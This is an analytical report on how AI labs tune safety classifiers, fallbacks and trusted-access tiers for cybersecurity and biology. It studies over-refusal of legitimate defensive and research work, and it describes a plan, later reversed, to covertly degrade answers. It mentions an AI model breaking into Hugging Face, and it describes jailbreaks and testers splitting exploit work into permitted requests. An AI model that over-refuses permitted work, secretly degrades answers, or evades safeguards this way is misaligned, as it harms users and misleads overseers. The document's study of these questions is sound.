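Anthropic also argues that setting the cutoff well short of the dangerous requests limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one kind of answer, and a jailbreak that gets slightly past the cutoff reaches only material that Anthropic blocked out of caution.

Anthropic applied this reasoning to a jailbreak that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026, which led to US export controls and the suspension of Fable 5. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak exposed no ability unique to its strongest models.

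That is good evidence of low uplift in this case. It is weaker evidence that the jailbreak stayed inside the margin, because Anthropic's list puts exploit development among the high-risk uses. The demonstration was fairly harmless because other models could produce it, but a classifier cannot easily tell that from the request. Searching for flaws raises the same problem, because Anthropic wants to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find. Nobody knows how hard an undiscovered flaw is to find, and the difficulty changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

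### Does the margin cover the right requests?

Lowering a classifier's cutoff to add a safety margin works only if dangerous requests score higher than harmless ones. If the classifier ranks them badly, a lower cutoff blocks many more harmless requests before it catches the harmful ones.

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested this ranking in *CyberDualEval* with 430 known software flaws. For each flaw, they asked models to find and explain it, to write a proof of concept that triggers it, and to write a working attack. The browser request asks for a proof of concept. Three security experts rated the proofs of concept from 1 to 4 by how far each would advance an attack, where 1 means the file only triggers the flaw and 4 means it achieves the attacker's goal or needs only a trivial change to do so.

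The researchers then checked whether the ratings matched real attacks. They gave an open-weight model from DeepSeek finished proofs of concept and asked it to turn them into exploits. Level 4 examples raised its successes from 15 of 27 to 26 of 27, and level 3 examples from 14 of 24 to 17 of 24. But in about 18% of comparisons, two experts put the same proof of concept on opposite sides of the line between levels 2 and 3.

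With that line as the boundary between safe and risky requests, five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. All five refused every proof of concept, whatever its risk level. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, the most restrictive, also refused about half of the requests to find and explain a flaw. Opus 4.8 refused lower-risk proofs of concept more often (93%) than higher-risk ones (76%).

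Saebo and colleagues scored each model by adding the share of safe requests it accepted to the share of risky ones it refused and subtracting 1, so a perfect model scores 1. GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 0.724, but a fixed rule that accepts every request for an explanation and refuses everything else would score slightly higher, at 0.733.

The providers' filters and fallbacks produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so these results mostly describe the labs' classifiers. The researchers counted a fallback as a refusal, which overstates what some users lost. A lab may also have good reason to refuse all proofs of concept until it can check who is asking, but a better cutoff would not undo that decision to restrict a whole type of work.

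Research on biology has also found that frequent refusals are a poor sign of good judgment. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions. One version concerned a harmless human protein, another a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at distinguishing between the levels of risk, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse than earlier versions at distinguishing them and no better at catching dual-use requests.

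It may be right to answer even a prompt in the riskiest group. One such prompt is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. The benchmark therefore measures whether models respond to differences in risk, and a high score does not mean that every refusal was right.

Some dangerous requests may look so harmless that a classifier scores them well below its cutoff. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on the biology behind it. A task with suspicious keywords could be refused while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file went unnoticed. Lowering the cutoff would mostly block more requests that contain alarming words and do little to catch hazards hidden in files.

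An attacker can also divide a harmful task into requests that the rules allow. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try to reproduce exploits for known flaws using Fable 5.1. After about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, the testers had no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and no universal jailbreak. They reported 11 partial successes. In ten of them, they had split the work into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy permits, such as requests for fixes and tests to verify them. The margin did not affect those ten cases because the testers could stay on the permitted side of it.

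### What the rule leaves out

The decision rule needs a value for *H*, and nobody knows it well. In the table, dividing all the harms by 100 moves the cutoff by about the same factor. A lab can hardly estimate the harm from one answer about a pathogen to within a factor of 100, so it can use the rule to see which way to move a cutoff but not to calculate the correct one.

Attackers also adapt and retry, while the rule treats each request on its own. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting through within 14 tries. A lab that sees repeated blocks on one account should therefore raise its estimate of *p* for that account's next request. But many harmful projects need a series of correct answers. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at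 each step. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is only 0.6%. Even an imperfect classifier can therefore prevent much of the harm, provided the attacker cannot retry each step.

A single value for *q* is also misleading, because a block harms some users far more than others. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team tried to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the hosted models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models the team tried. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign, so by its own standards these blocks were false positives.

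The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers, and within hours finished work that would usually take days. This limited the damage, but a smaller organization might not have had the hardware or staff to do the same. Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Defenders who explain that their request is legitimate are sometimes refused more often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from students defending computer systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall and 43.8% of those about making systems more secure. They refused more often when the students said they had permission, and removing such statements lowered refusals from 21.8% to 13.7%. Those models are old, but Saebo and colleagues saw a similar effect in Opus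 5.5. On a smaller set of tasks, it accepted 53.4% of safe requests when the user gave no explanation and between 37.0% and 50.7% when the user gave a legitimate reason. Labs have some reason to ignore such claims, since attackers can make them too.

When a classifier blocks medical research, the loss may take years to become apparent. Legitimate research can involve pathogens and toxins. For example, developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Blocks can also halt automated research. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of a protein-design pipeline ends the whole run.

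Finally, people whose work is repeatedly blocked can leave. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads", and that open models let his team work without asking permission. He has an interest in saying this because his company's business depends on open models, but his team did switch to them. When these users leave, the lab loses their business and any chance to learn from their false positives.

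Malicious users can also leave, since an attacker whom the lab blocks can turn to an open-weight model instead of the fallback. In CyberDualEval, the three open-weight models rarely refused and succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks. The lab should therefore set *h* to the harm possible with the best model the attacker can still get. Where open models are nearly as good as the lab's, *h* is close to *H* and a wide block mostly inconveniences honest users. The case for a wide margin is strongest where the lab's model is much more capable than any model an attacker could run without safeguards.

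## How have labs adjusted safeguards after launch?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with stricter safeguards than it wanted and promised to narrow them. It changed them at least five times between June and November 2026, and one change made them stricter. Anthropic measured all the figures in the table. Pogorelec (2026) reported the figures for Fable 5.2 in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

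| Date | Change | Reported effect | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with cautious classifiers and most biology and chemistry blocked | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Early data, all restricted topics |
| June 11 | A hidden safeguard on building AI models becomes visible | No figure for the new version | The hidden version was expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic |
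| July 1 | Fable 5 returns from a suspension with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding and debugging requests flagged | No figure |
| August 7 | Anthropic rewrites the biology rules and retrains the classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Anthropic's testing across its products |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 gets more precise cybersecurity safeguards and may look for software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session | Claude Code, compared with Fable 5's previous safeguards |
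| November 9 | Fable 5.2 blocks fewer requests | About 55% fewer blocks (cybersecurity 60%, biology 40%) | Early testing in claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, compared with Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, three days after its public launch, following a report that its safeguards could be bypassed. It brought the model back on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but would also interrupt routine programming more often.

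Anthropic narrowed the safeguards as promised, but some users waited much longer than others. It loosened them for everyday health questions after about two months. For programmers, it first tightened the checks, then loosened them 12 weeks after launch. Professional biologists outside an access program are still waiting, because Fable 5.2 continues to block most biology research.

### Why Anthropic started with broad blocks

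Anthropic put robustness and coverage ahead of precision in Fable 5's safeguards so that it could launch sooner, according to the model's system card. The company was also short of time to build them. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

Test results also contributed to Anthropic's broad block in biology. The company concluded that Mythos 5 did not meet its higher threshold for biological weapons, which is the ability to replace scarce experts, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

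The strongest piece of evidence came from an exercise on a harmless task, planning how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using AI models and had 16 hours to produce a plan. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

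Six teams are too few to prove much, and defending crops differs from making a weapon. But if a generalist using the model can match a specialist, a lab has reason to worry about research questions as well as the narrow list of weapons questions its older classifiers blocked.

Starting with broad safeguards makes mistakes easier to correct. If a classifier blocks a harmless question about blood tests, the lab can fix it and the user can ask again, but the lab can't take back a model's answer to a dangerous question. Once the model is public, the lab can learn from real requests.

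This argument assumes that the lab will narrow the block and that users will tolerate it until then. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to loosen the safeguards, in addition to having promised to do so.

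### What users ran into

The block on biology drew the most ridicule. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* called it a running joke and quoted an observer who said that, even after the August update, Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users complained that the safeguards had stopped their sessions mid-task.

Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that Fable 5 had automatically rerouted his routine defensive tasks, including incident response, attack detection and basic forensic work. At least some of these reroutings were probably false positives, judging by Anthropic's list of benign uses.

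Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

These complaints are compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because that figure is an average and some users are blocked more often than others. Anthropic also published the figure on launch day, so it can hardly be based on the general public's use of the model.

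In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz fairly noted in Anthropic's defense that nobody had to use Fable, and that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before. That defense weakens as people come to depend on the newer model for long tasks, where switching models halfway through can do more damage than a weaker answer to a single question.

Complaints show where a classifier fails but not how often, since few people post about requests that went through. Benchmark results help a little. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so Fable 5.1's safeguards seem to have lowered its score by about five percentage points, even though an Opus model took over the blocked tasks.

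The safeguards also intervened during AutomationBench, a test of everyday business workflows. Fable 5 scored 17.1%, while the supposedly weaker Opus 5 scored 26.9%. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero on every task where a safeguard intervened but did not publish the number of those tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gap the safeguards explain.

### What changed in August

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to exempt a wider range of harmless uses, such as interpreting laboratory results, understanding symptoms, learning biology and helping healthcare professionals with clinical work. It then retrained the classifier.

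The experts' comments on the new rules matter because retraining the classifier cannot fix a bad rule. If the constitution puts a routine clinical question in the restricted category, even a perfectly trained classifier will block it.

The block still covers virology, toxicology and molecule design. A patient can ask Fable 5 what a viral load result means, but a virologist who asks how a mutation changes the virus will probably get an answer from Opus 5 instead.

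Anthropic attributed the result to both a smaller safety margin and a classifier that had become better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. A smaller margin may let more misuse through, which a better classifier need not do. Anthropic did not say how much of the 85% came from each, and it gave no figure for harmful requests missed before and after the change.

### What the percentages measure

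Cybersecurity interventions dropped in September partly because Anthropic began to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still redirects requests to write exploits, scan compiled programs for flaws, or do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. It did not say how much of the 60% drop came from the change.

*Made with Fable 5.1* also describes the drop as 60% fewer false positives in one passage and, in another, as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These figures are not equivalent, because interventions include correct blocks. Suppose a classifier intervenes 100 times, 80 times wrongly and 20 times rightly. If the total falls to 40 and all 20 correct blocks remain, interventions have fallen by 60%, but false positives have fallen by 75%, from 80 to 20.

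The 85% drop in biology fallbacks has a similar problem, because Anthropic has described its scope in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, it applied the same figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August update was meant to let those requests through, so a student may see a drop of that size while a toxicologist sees almost none. Axios listed the 85% drop among the changes that came with Fable 5.1, but the figure refers to the August update, so adding it to September's improvements would count it twice.

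The two 60% drops cannot be combined into a total reduction of 84% in cybersecurity blocks (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84), because they were measured differently. The September figure counts interventions per session in a programming tool, while the November figure counts blocks across three products, one of them a chat application. Users ask these products for different things, so a change that helps programmers a lot may do little for people who mostly chat.

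The starting points also differ. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5, which seem to be the ones it had tightened at the end of June. Some of the September improvement may therefore only have undone that tightening. The improvement went further, though, because Anthropic reported in the Fable 5.1 system card that the model had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, without giving a number.

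The same document says that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. A wider margin alone would mean more blocks, so the drop must have come from a better classifier, the new permission to look for flaws, or both. Fable 5.1's safeguards still triggered more often than those on Opus 5.

We also can't work out how many sessions now involve a fallback. For example, 100 sessions might contain 20 blocks, with 16 in one session and one in each of four others. Removing 12 of the 16 would cut total blocks by 60% but still leave five sessions with a block. Removing the four single blocks would cut the total by only 20% but leave just one session affected. The share of sessions affected is more useful to most users, and Anthropic has published it only for the launch.

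The November figures suggest that cybersecurity causes more blocks than biology. Assuming the two topics account for nearly all blocks, a 60% drop in cybersecurity blocks and a 40% drop in biology blocks produce a 55% drop overall only if about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. By the same calculation, cybersecurity still accounts for about two thirds of the blocks on Fable 5.2. Because Anthropic rounded the figures, these shares could be off by a good deal.

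A drop in blocked requests proves little about a safeguard's quality unless we know how misuse changed, because a lab could eliminate blocks by switching the classifier off. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. For Fable 5.1, it hired two outside organizations to test the cybersecurity safeguards and had the security company Gray Swan run automated attacks. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This makes a serious loss of protection less likely, but it does not show what share of ordinary harmful requests gets through.

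### The safeguard that users could not see

The biggest dispute at launch was over a restriction that affected very few users. Besides the topics in its announcement, Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models, including work on the data systems used to train a model, writing software for training across many computers, and designing specialized chips.

Anthropic originally disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card that it would make the model's answers to certain requests less effective without telling the user, rather than hand those requests to another model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

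According to the passage, Anthropic could alter the prompt before the model read it, add a steering vector to the model's activations, or apply a small amount of extra training that changed only a few of the model's weights. A steering vector is a set of numbers used to push the model's behavior in a chosen direction.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. For those organizations, the affected share could have been much larger. If every organization sent the same amount of traffic and all the affected requests came from this group, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of the group's requests. AI developers probably send far more traffic than the average customer, so the real share was likely lower, but it could still have been a noticeable part of their work.

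Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a ban does not stop the people most willing to break it. Anthropic wanted a technical measure that would, because it thought Claude might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards, although it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote that losing access to the best models for his work in an "under the table fashion" was appalling. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he was more tolerant of the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, which he found frustrating but within Anthropic's rights.

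Other critics were more concerned about who would benefit than about the secrecy. Goldman quoted Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI. Howard argued that Anthropic would use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would widen the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy would lend support to people who believe that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

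A hidden safeguard also makes bad answers hard to diagnose. When a researcher gets poor code from the model, the cause may be a hard task, an unclear prompt or the safeguard. Without notice that the safeguard was triggered, the researcher may spend days looking for a mistake that isn't there. Someone comparing AI models may publish a score that understates what the model can do. Users can't report false positives because they can't distinguish them from ordinary bad answers, so the lab loses one of the main ways of finding errors in its classifier.

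Visible safeguards are easier to probe than hidden ones. When a notice shows that the classifier has fired, an evasive user can reword the request until the notice no longer appears and learn which wordings work. If the model quietly gives a worse answer instead, that user has a harder time telling success from failure, but honest users get misleading answers.

Anthropic reversed its decision almost immediately. By June 10, it had apologized and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a similar statement to Wired, in which the company said it would make the safeguard visible. Anthropic recorded the change in the system card's June 11 changelog, which links to a post from its developer account. Since then, it has handled flagged requests openly, as it does flagged requests about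 hacking.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. An increase would make sense if a visible safeguard has to block more borderline requests to withstand probing. Even so, Anthropic's case for treating AI development differently was weak, because it had used visible fallbacks for hacking and biology from the first day, and attackers have strong reasons to probe those too.

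The reversal addressed the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Howard's objection still applies, since Anthropic can use the unrestricted model for research in which it limits competitors.

### OpenAI's changes for ordinary users

Four months earlier, in February 2026, OpenAI switched some users to another model without telling them, though apparently not by design. It began sending suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to GPT-5.2 before it had finished adding notices to all versions of Codex. OpenAI said that a test version of the command-line program already showed the notices and that the other versions would follow within days.

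In the meantime, some users had to find out for themselves that Codex had switched models. On February 12, a paying customer wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logging, which listed GPT-5.2 as the responding model. The switch later happened again, even though the customer had verified their identity with OpenAI. A bug reportedly caused some of the false flags, and OpenAI appears to have fixed it.

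Codex users rerouted to GPT-5.2 could at least look up which model had answered, and they got that model's normal work. Under Fable's original safeguard, users would have received an answer that Anthropic had deliberately made worse, and the log would still have listed Fable 5 as the model.

A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* accused the company of taking back access through "false triggers about cybersecurity". The user also quoted OpenAI's plan to add notices throughout Codex, with a link to the program for verified users. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that the notices appeared in the command-line program and the app by the end of April.

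False positives were still occurring then. Vaughan pointed to dozens of cases that developers had reported on Codex's public GitHub page. Nearly three months after OpenAI announced its plan to move away from account-level checks, it could still reroute all of a user's requests in response to repeated flags.

OpenAI's later changes mostly added protection. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI extended its defenses against universal jailbreaks and introduced classifiers that read the model's activations. For GPT-6 Astra, it trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably and gave higher-risk accounts a stricter limit. Anthropic loosened Fable's safeguards mainly by permitting more tasks for everyone, while OpenAI increasingly varied what it permits by user. OpenAI's approach spares legitimate customers unnecessary restrictions if it judges them correctly, but those it misjudges may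 find the mistake hard to spot, because a refusal under the stricter limit can look like any other refusal.

OpenAI's monitor for unauthorized actions by Astra can also interrupt harmless work, including long-running agent tasks. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The same monitor may therefore pause customers' work less often with Astra than it would have with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the figure comes from OpenAI's own tasks, and it does not separate false alarms from real misbehavior.

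OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones, but its safety overview gave no figures for this. If so, OpenAI improved the model's judgment rather than just making it stricter or more lenient. The CyberDualEval tests offer some outside support, as Astra had the best balance between accepting safe requests and refusing risky ones. Those tests do not measure how often it interrupts ordinary users.

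OpenAI has been vague about the scale of the problem. In February it expected its checks to affect "a very small portion" of Codex traffic. Its current rules for companies that use its cybersecurity models through the API refer to "only a small portion" and describe the checks as still being calibrated. A company that loses access by mistake can ask support to restore it before the seven-day limit runs out. OpenAI does not appear to have published a false-positive rate for any of these models, or any figures on how the settings changed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's checks interrupt a typical programmer more or less often than they did in February.

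## Who gets access with fewer safeguards?

Even a precise classifier cannot distinguish a browser's developer from an intruder if both send the same request, so a lab has to know who is asking. Under trusted access, a lab vets users and gives those it approves a model with fewer restrictions. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reported running into one of Claude's blocks in the morning and getting Anthropic's approval by the afternoon.

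Vetting lowers the chance that a given request is harmful. As an invented example, suppose that one in 100 people who ask for exploits is malicious, and that a lab approves 90% of the honest applicants and 2% of the malicious ones. About one in 4,500 approved users is then malicious, so the lab might answer an approved user's request and block the same request from a stranger. However, the lab also turns away a tenth of the honest applicants.

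### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic describes the process in the most detail. According to its help page *Cyber Verification Program*, people apply through an online portal, either for themselves or for an organization. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and those who want to do offensive testing must also send evidence of their experience.

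Approval often has no effect until someone turns the access on. On most of Anthropic's products, an administrator must assign the access to particular roles or workspaces. OpenAI also leaves its reduced restrictions off by default, and in its Codex app an approved user must switch them on before making a request. An analyst can therefore keep the ordinary safeguards for everyday work and lift them only for a task that needs it.

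Approved users still face some blocks. For all users, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. In an approval email published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic added that it would keep blocking ransomware development and linked to a form for reporting mistaken blocks.

Anthropic also continues to monitor approved users. By default, they must let the company store their conversations so that its staff can review what automated systems flag. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

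### OpenAI's route from one program to two tiers

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), verified users could do potentially high-risk security work with fewer interruptions. OpenAI still prohibited them from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program.

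In April, OpenAI began widening the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to AppSec Santa, it also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which only verified defenders could use.

By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards either stopped the chat or offered something safer, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

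The user then asked GPT-5.5 to test the exploit on a live web address. It declined, even though the user was verified, and suggested a check that did not involve an attack. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, wrote a program to carry out the attack and tried it successfully on a local test server. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. OpenAI still barred verified users at both levels from credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

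In August, OpenAI reorganized access into two tiers under its Daybreak brand. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red adds advanced security testing and the specialized models, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports a large gap between the tiers in OpenAI's results on a set of sensitive requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's training still made it refuse most of these tasks. Since the set covers advanced offensive work, we can learn little from it about how much Blue helps someone who analyzes malware.

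Blue has since become less useful for people who want the newest models. By late November, Blue users still had the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and only Red lifted them. OpenAI accepts individuals for Blue, but only organizations can apply for Red. An independent researcher can therefore get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but normally not from OpenAI's best models. Organizations with Red access still need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

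### Anthropic's programs for defenders and biologists

Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026. At first, the program reduced safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. The more capable Mythos models went to partners in Project Glasswing, a restricted release to organizations that secure critical software. In October, Anthropic reorganized its trusted access into three tiers, all of which now include Mythos 5.2 as well as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

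Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Organizations and individuals can apply, including bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development for organizations whose staff look for weaknesses in systems by attacking them with permission. Specialized Access is for the few teams that test critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each applicant for this tier with the US government.

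Anthropic gives verified individuals its strongest cybersecurity model but limits what they can do with it, while OpenAI mostly reserves reduced safeguards on its strongest models for organizations. Anthropic's approach is better for an independent researcher who wants to find and confirm flaws. At both companies, a professional security tester who works alone cannot apply for the tier for offensive work.

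Biologists can apply through a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It had enrolled its first participants when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September. According to Anthropic, the program replaces the usual biology safeguards with ones designed for professional research and leaves all the others in place. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply for access to the newer model. The company appears to have published far less about who qualifies for biology access than about who qualifies for cybersecurity access.

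This table shows what each kind of user should get under Anthropic's rules in early December 2026. Approved users may still run into false positives.

| Request | Ordinary user | Verified defender | Verified biologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in one's own source code | Fable 5.2 answers | Mythos 5.2 answers | Same cybersecurity limits as for an ordinary user |
| Write a working exploit | Opus 4.8 answers instead | Mythos 5.2 answers for the Red Team and Specialized tiers; Defense Access does not cover it | Same cybersecurity limits as for an ordinary user |
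| Explain how a mutation changes a virus | Opus 5 usually answers instead | Biology safeguards still apply | Mythos 5.2 answers, within the program's limits |

OpenAI's counterpart for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is harder to enter. It is open to select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, and they request an application through their account representative. OpenAI reviews each institution's biosafety and security controls and what it plans to do. For approved institutions, OpenAI's models give more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still refuse to help with weapons.

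AI developers have good reason to vet institutions in biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that a model can write an exploit and use it directly, while someone who wants to cause biological harm still needs materials, equipment and laboratory work. An institution that controls who enters its laboratory and what they order therefore adds a barrier beyond the model's safeguards. That barrier does not help if an approved researcher passes the model's answers to someone outside the institution.

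### Stolen accounts, insiders and front companies

Anyone who takes over an approved account gets its access. In the invented example above, about one in 4,500 approved users was malicious from the start. If thieves took over one in 1,000 approved accounts, the stolen accounts would outnumber those held by malicious users by more than four to one. How well customers protect their accounts can therefore matter more than how carefully the lab checks their identities.

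OpenAI and Anthropic both set login requirements for access with fewer safeguards. Since June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most capable and permissive cybersecurity models to have a phishing-resistant login, which a fake website cannot capture. Organizations can instead attest that their own login system offers the same protection. Anthropic requires a second login factor for Defense Access and limits API keys, the passwords that programs use, to seven days. From December 15, it will also require phishing-resistant logins for that tier and stop accepting long-lived keys.

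Anthropic relies on customers' assurances for some of these conditions but enforces others itself. On its developer platform, for example, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements.

Account sharing and insiders are harder to deal with. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users and Specialized Access at 25, and requires background checks for both. Defense Access has no default cap, and on the Team plan it applies to every user, so a marketing assistant gets the same reduced safeguards as a security engineer.

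A lab can learn little from a background check about what an employee will do later. It also can't easily tell whether an approved tester has permission to attack a particular system. In OpenAI's React example, the user named a live web address but gave no evidence of permission to test it. A paid tester and a tester abusing their access would write the same request. Anthropic asks organizations' own red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic can enforce that promise afterwards, but the promise isn't a check on each request. OpenAI acknowledged in May that expanding access would require more confidence about which systems users target and whether they have authorization.

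A patient attacker might also create a company that qualifies. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A well-funded criminal group or a state could probably meet these requirements. If Anthropic required more, it would also exclude more honest new firms.

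Anthropic relies less on vetting by giving some customers the model's results without access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this approach for Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos in the background to scan a customer's code for flaws. The customer receives a list of findings with suggested fixes but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Pogorelec reported that companies on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Claude Security without joining the verification program. This carries less risk than giving them the model, but a description of an unfixed flaw still helps anyone who wants to attack the same software elsewhere.

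### Who gets left out

Large organizations can meet the requirements for offensive work more easily. A company's in-house red team can qualify for Red Team Access partly by showing the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a recognized security certificate, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. Many large companies already have these. A consultant who works alone cannot qualify, even with an excellent record.

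Critics objected to this kind of selection early on. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described running into Claude's new restrictions in April, while Anthropic was giving Mythos to companies it had "hand-selected". Helton also argued that AI agents greatly speed up a red team's work. If so, testers without access fall behind both their approved competitors and the attackers they are supposed to imitate.

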